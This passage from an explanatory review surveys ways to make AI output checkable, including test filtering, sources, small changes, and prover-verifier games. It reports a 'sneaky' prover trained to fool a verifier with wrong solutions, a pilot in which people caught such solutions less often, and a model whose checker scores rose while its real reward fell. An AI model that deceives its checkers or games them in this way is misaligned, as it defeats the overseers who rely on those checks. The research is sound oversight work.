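Chen and colleagues' remedy is to run each test suite on a program known to be correct and discard any suite that rejects it. The surviving suites wrongly rejected at most about 5% of correct programs, but only 5% to 39% of suites survived. When the known program was used to correct the tests' expected results, three to ten times as many suites could be kept, and they still caught 94% of wrong programs. The models had chosen good situations to test but often got the expected results wrong. The remedy could work for a project like the translation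 of Bun, but not for a new program with no correct version yet.

### Making the output easier to check

Users can also ask for work in a form that is easier to check, whether a person or an AI checks it. Each technique in the table leaves part of the check undone.

| Technique | What the user still has to check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate, such as a formal proof | Whether the formal statement matches the claim | Writing the formal statement |
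| Quoted sources | Whether the source supports the claim, and what the answer leaves out | Opening and reading the sources |
| Small changes | Whether the pieces work together | More reviews, each with its own wait |
| Tests agreed beforehand | Whether the tests cover what the user wants without being too strict | Deciding what the software should do before seeing any of it |
| Training for checkable solutions | The reasoning, and whether it answers the right question | Fewer correct answers than training for correctness alone |

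Certificates have the best evidence behind them, since a proof checker rejects every invalid step, but they are available for the fewest outputs. Reddy M and Karmakar point out that nobody has found a way to turn a claim like "this drug target is promising" into a formal statement a computer could check.

The evidence for quoted sources is mixed. In the tests that Fok and Weld compared, explanations helped when people could use them to verify the AI's advice. But fact-checkers often found ChatGPT's wrong verdicts convincing when the verdicts came with quotations from Wikipedia. A quotation helps most when it is short and comes with a link to the exact passage, and when the user opens that link. No experiment described so far has measured how often users open the links.

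Small changes are easier to review, at least for AI reviewers. In Yang, He and colleagues' data, the odds of catching a bug fell by about 41% for each standard deviation in the (logarithmic) number of changed lines, which would lower a 72% catch rate to about 60%. Pull requests that mixed several kinds of change, such as source code, tests and settings, were also harder to review. But the researchers compared different pull requests, and nobody tested whether splitting the same change into pieces helps reviewers find more bugs. In the security benchmark, the number of files involved in the flaw made a large difference, while the size of the change made little. If a flaw comes from the way two files interact, reviewing each file in a separate pull request could make it harder to find.

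Tests written beforehand caught every bug in Zietsman's experiments, including those that all the AI reviewers missed. The comparison is unfair to the reviewers, because Zietsman already knew the bugs when the tests were written. A developer who hasn't thought of a fuel reserve rule won't write a test for it. Agreeing on tests first still stops an agent from building its own misreading of the request into the tests. A user can get most of this benefit by listing a few inputs and the results they should give, including awkward cases such as an order of exactly five items.

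### Training models to write for a weaker checker

Developers can also train a model to produce solutions that are easier to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first showed why this might be necessary. They trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model solved more problems, but its solutions became long and hard to read, and people given 45 seconds to judge each one became slower and less accurate.

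They then trained the model, called the prover, together with a much smaller model, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role, it gets the highest reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convince it.
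3. The next verifier trains on solutions from all the earlier rounds, including the deceptive ones, and the cycle repeats.

The helpful prover can't succeed for long with solutions that only sound right, because the verifier keeps learning from convincing but wrong solutions. Over several rounds, the prover's answers became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately, even though the training used no human judgments. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct. It still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They suggest that a model might avoid this loss by working out the answer in any way and then writing a separate explanation for the checker.

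People's accuracy may have risen because the helpful prover produced more correct solutions for them to accept as training went on, so the results don't show that people caught more wrong answers. Their accuracy on the sneaky prover's deliberately wrong solutions fell from round to round. That part of the experiment was a pilot with design flaws, but it suggests that the same training could make a dishonest model harder to catch. In one sneaky solution, the mistake was in translating the question into an equation, so a reader who checked only the algebra would have missed it.

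The verifier's size relative to the prover also matters. Training became unstable when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller, measured by the computing power used to train each model. When the two were the same size, the verifier didn't become harder to fool, and the solutions were hard for people to follow. The method also relied on problems with known answers, and someone developing a system to write legal advice or research plans wouldn't have those answers.

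Reddy M and Karmakar propose training a checker on later events when there is no answer key. A model would state its reasoning as claims with probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a change will make a program faster, and the checker would learn from how those claims turned out. They have tested only a small part of this, on code. When they trained a model against a fixed checker, the checker's scores rose while the reward from running the code fell by 90%. When they kept updating the checker with real results for 10% of the outputs, that reward ended up six times as high as with the fixed checker. Running code takes seconds, but a forecast about a drug or a company's strategy may take years to settle, and the checker would learn nothing from it until then.
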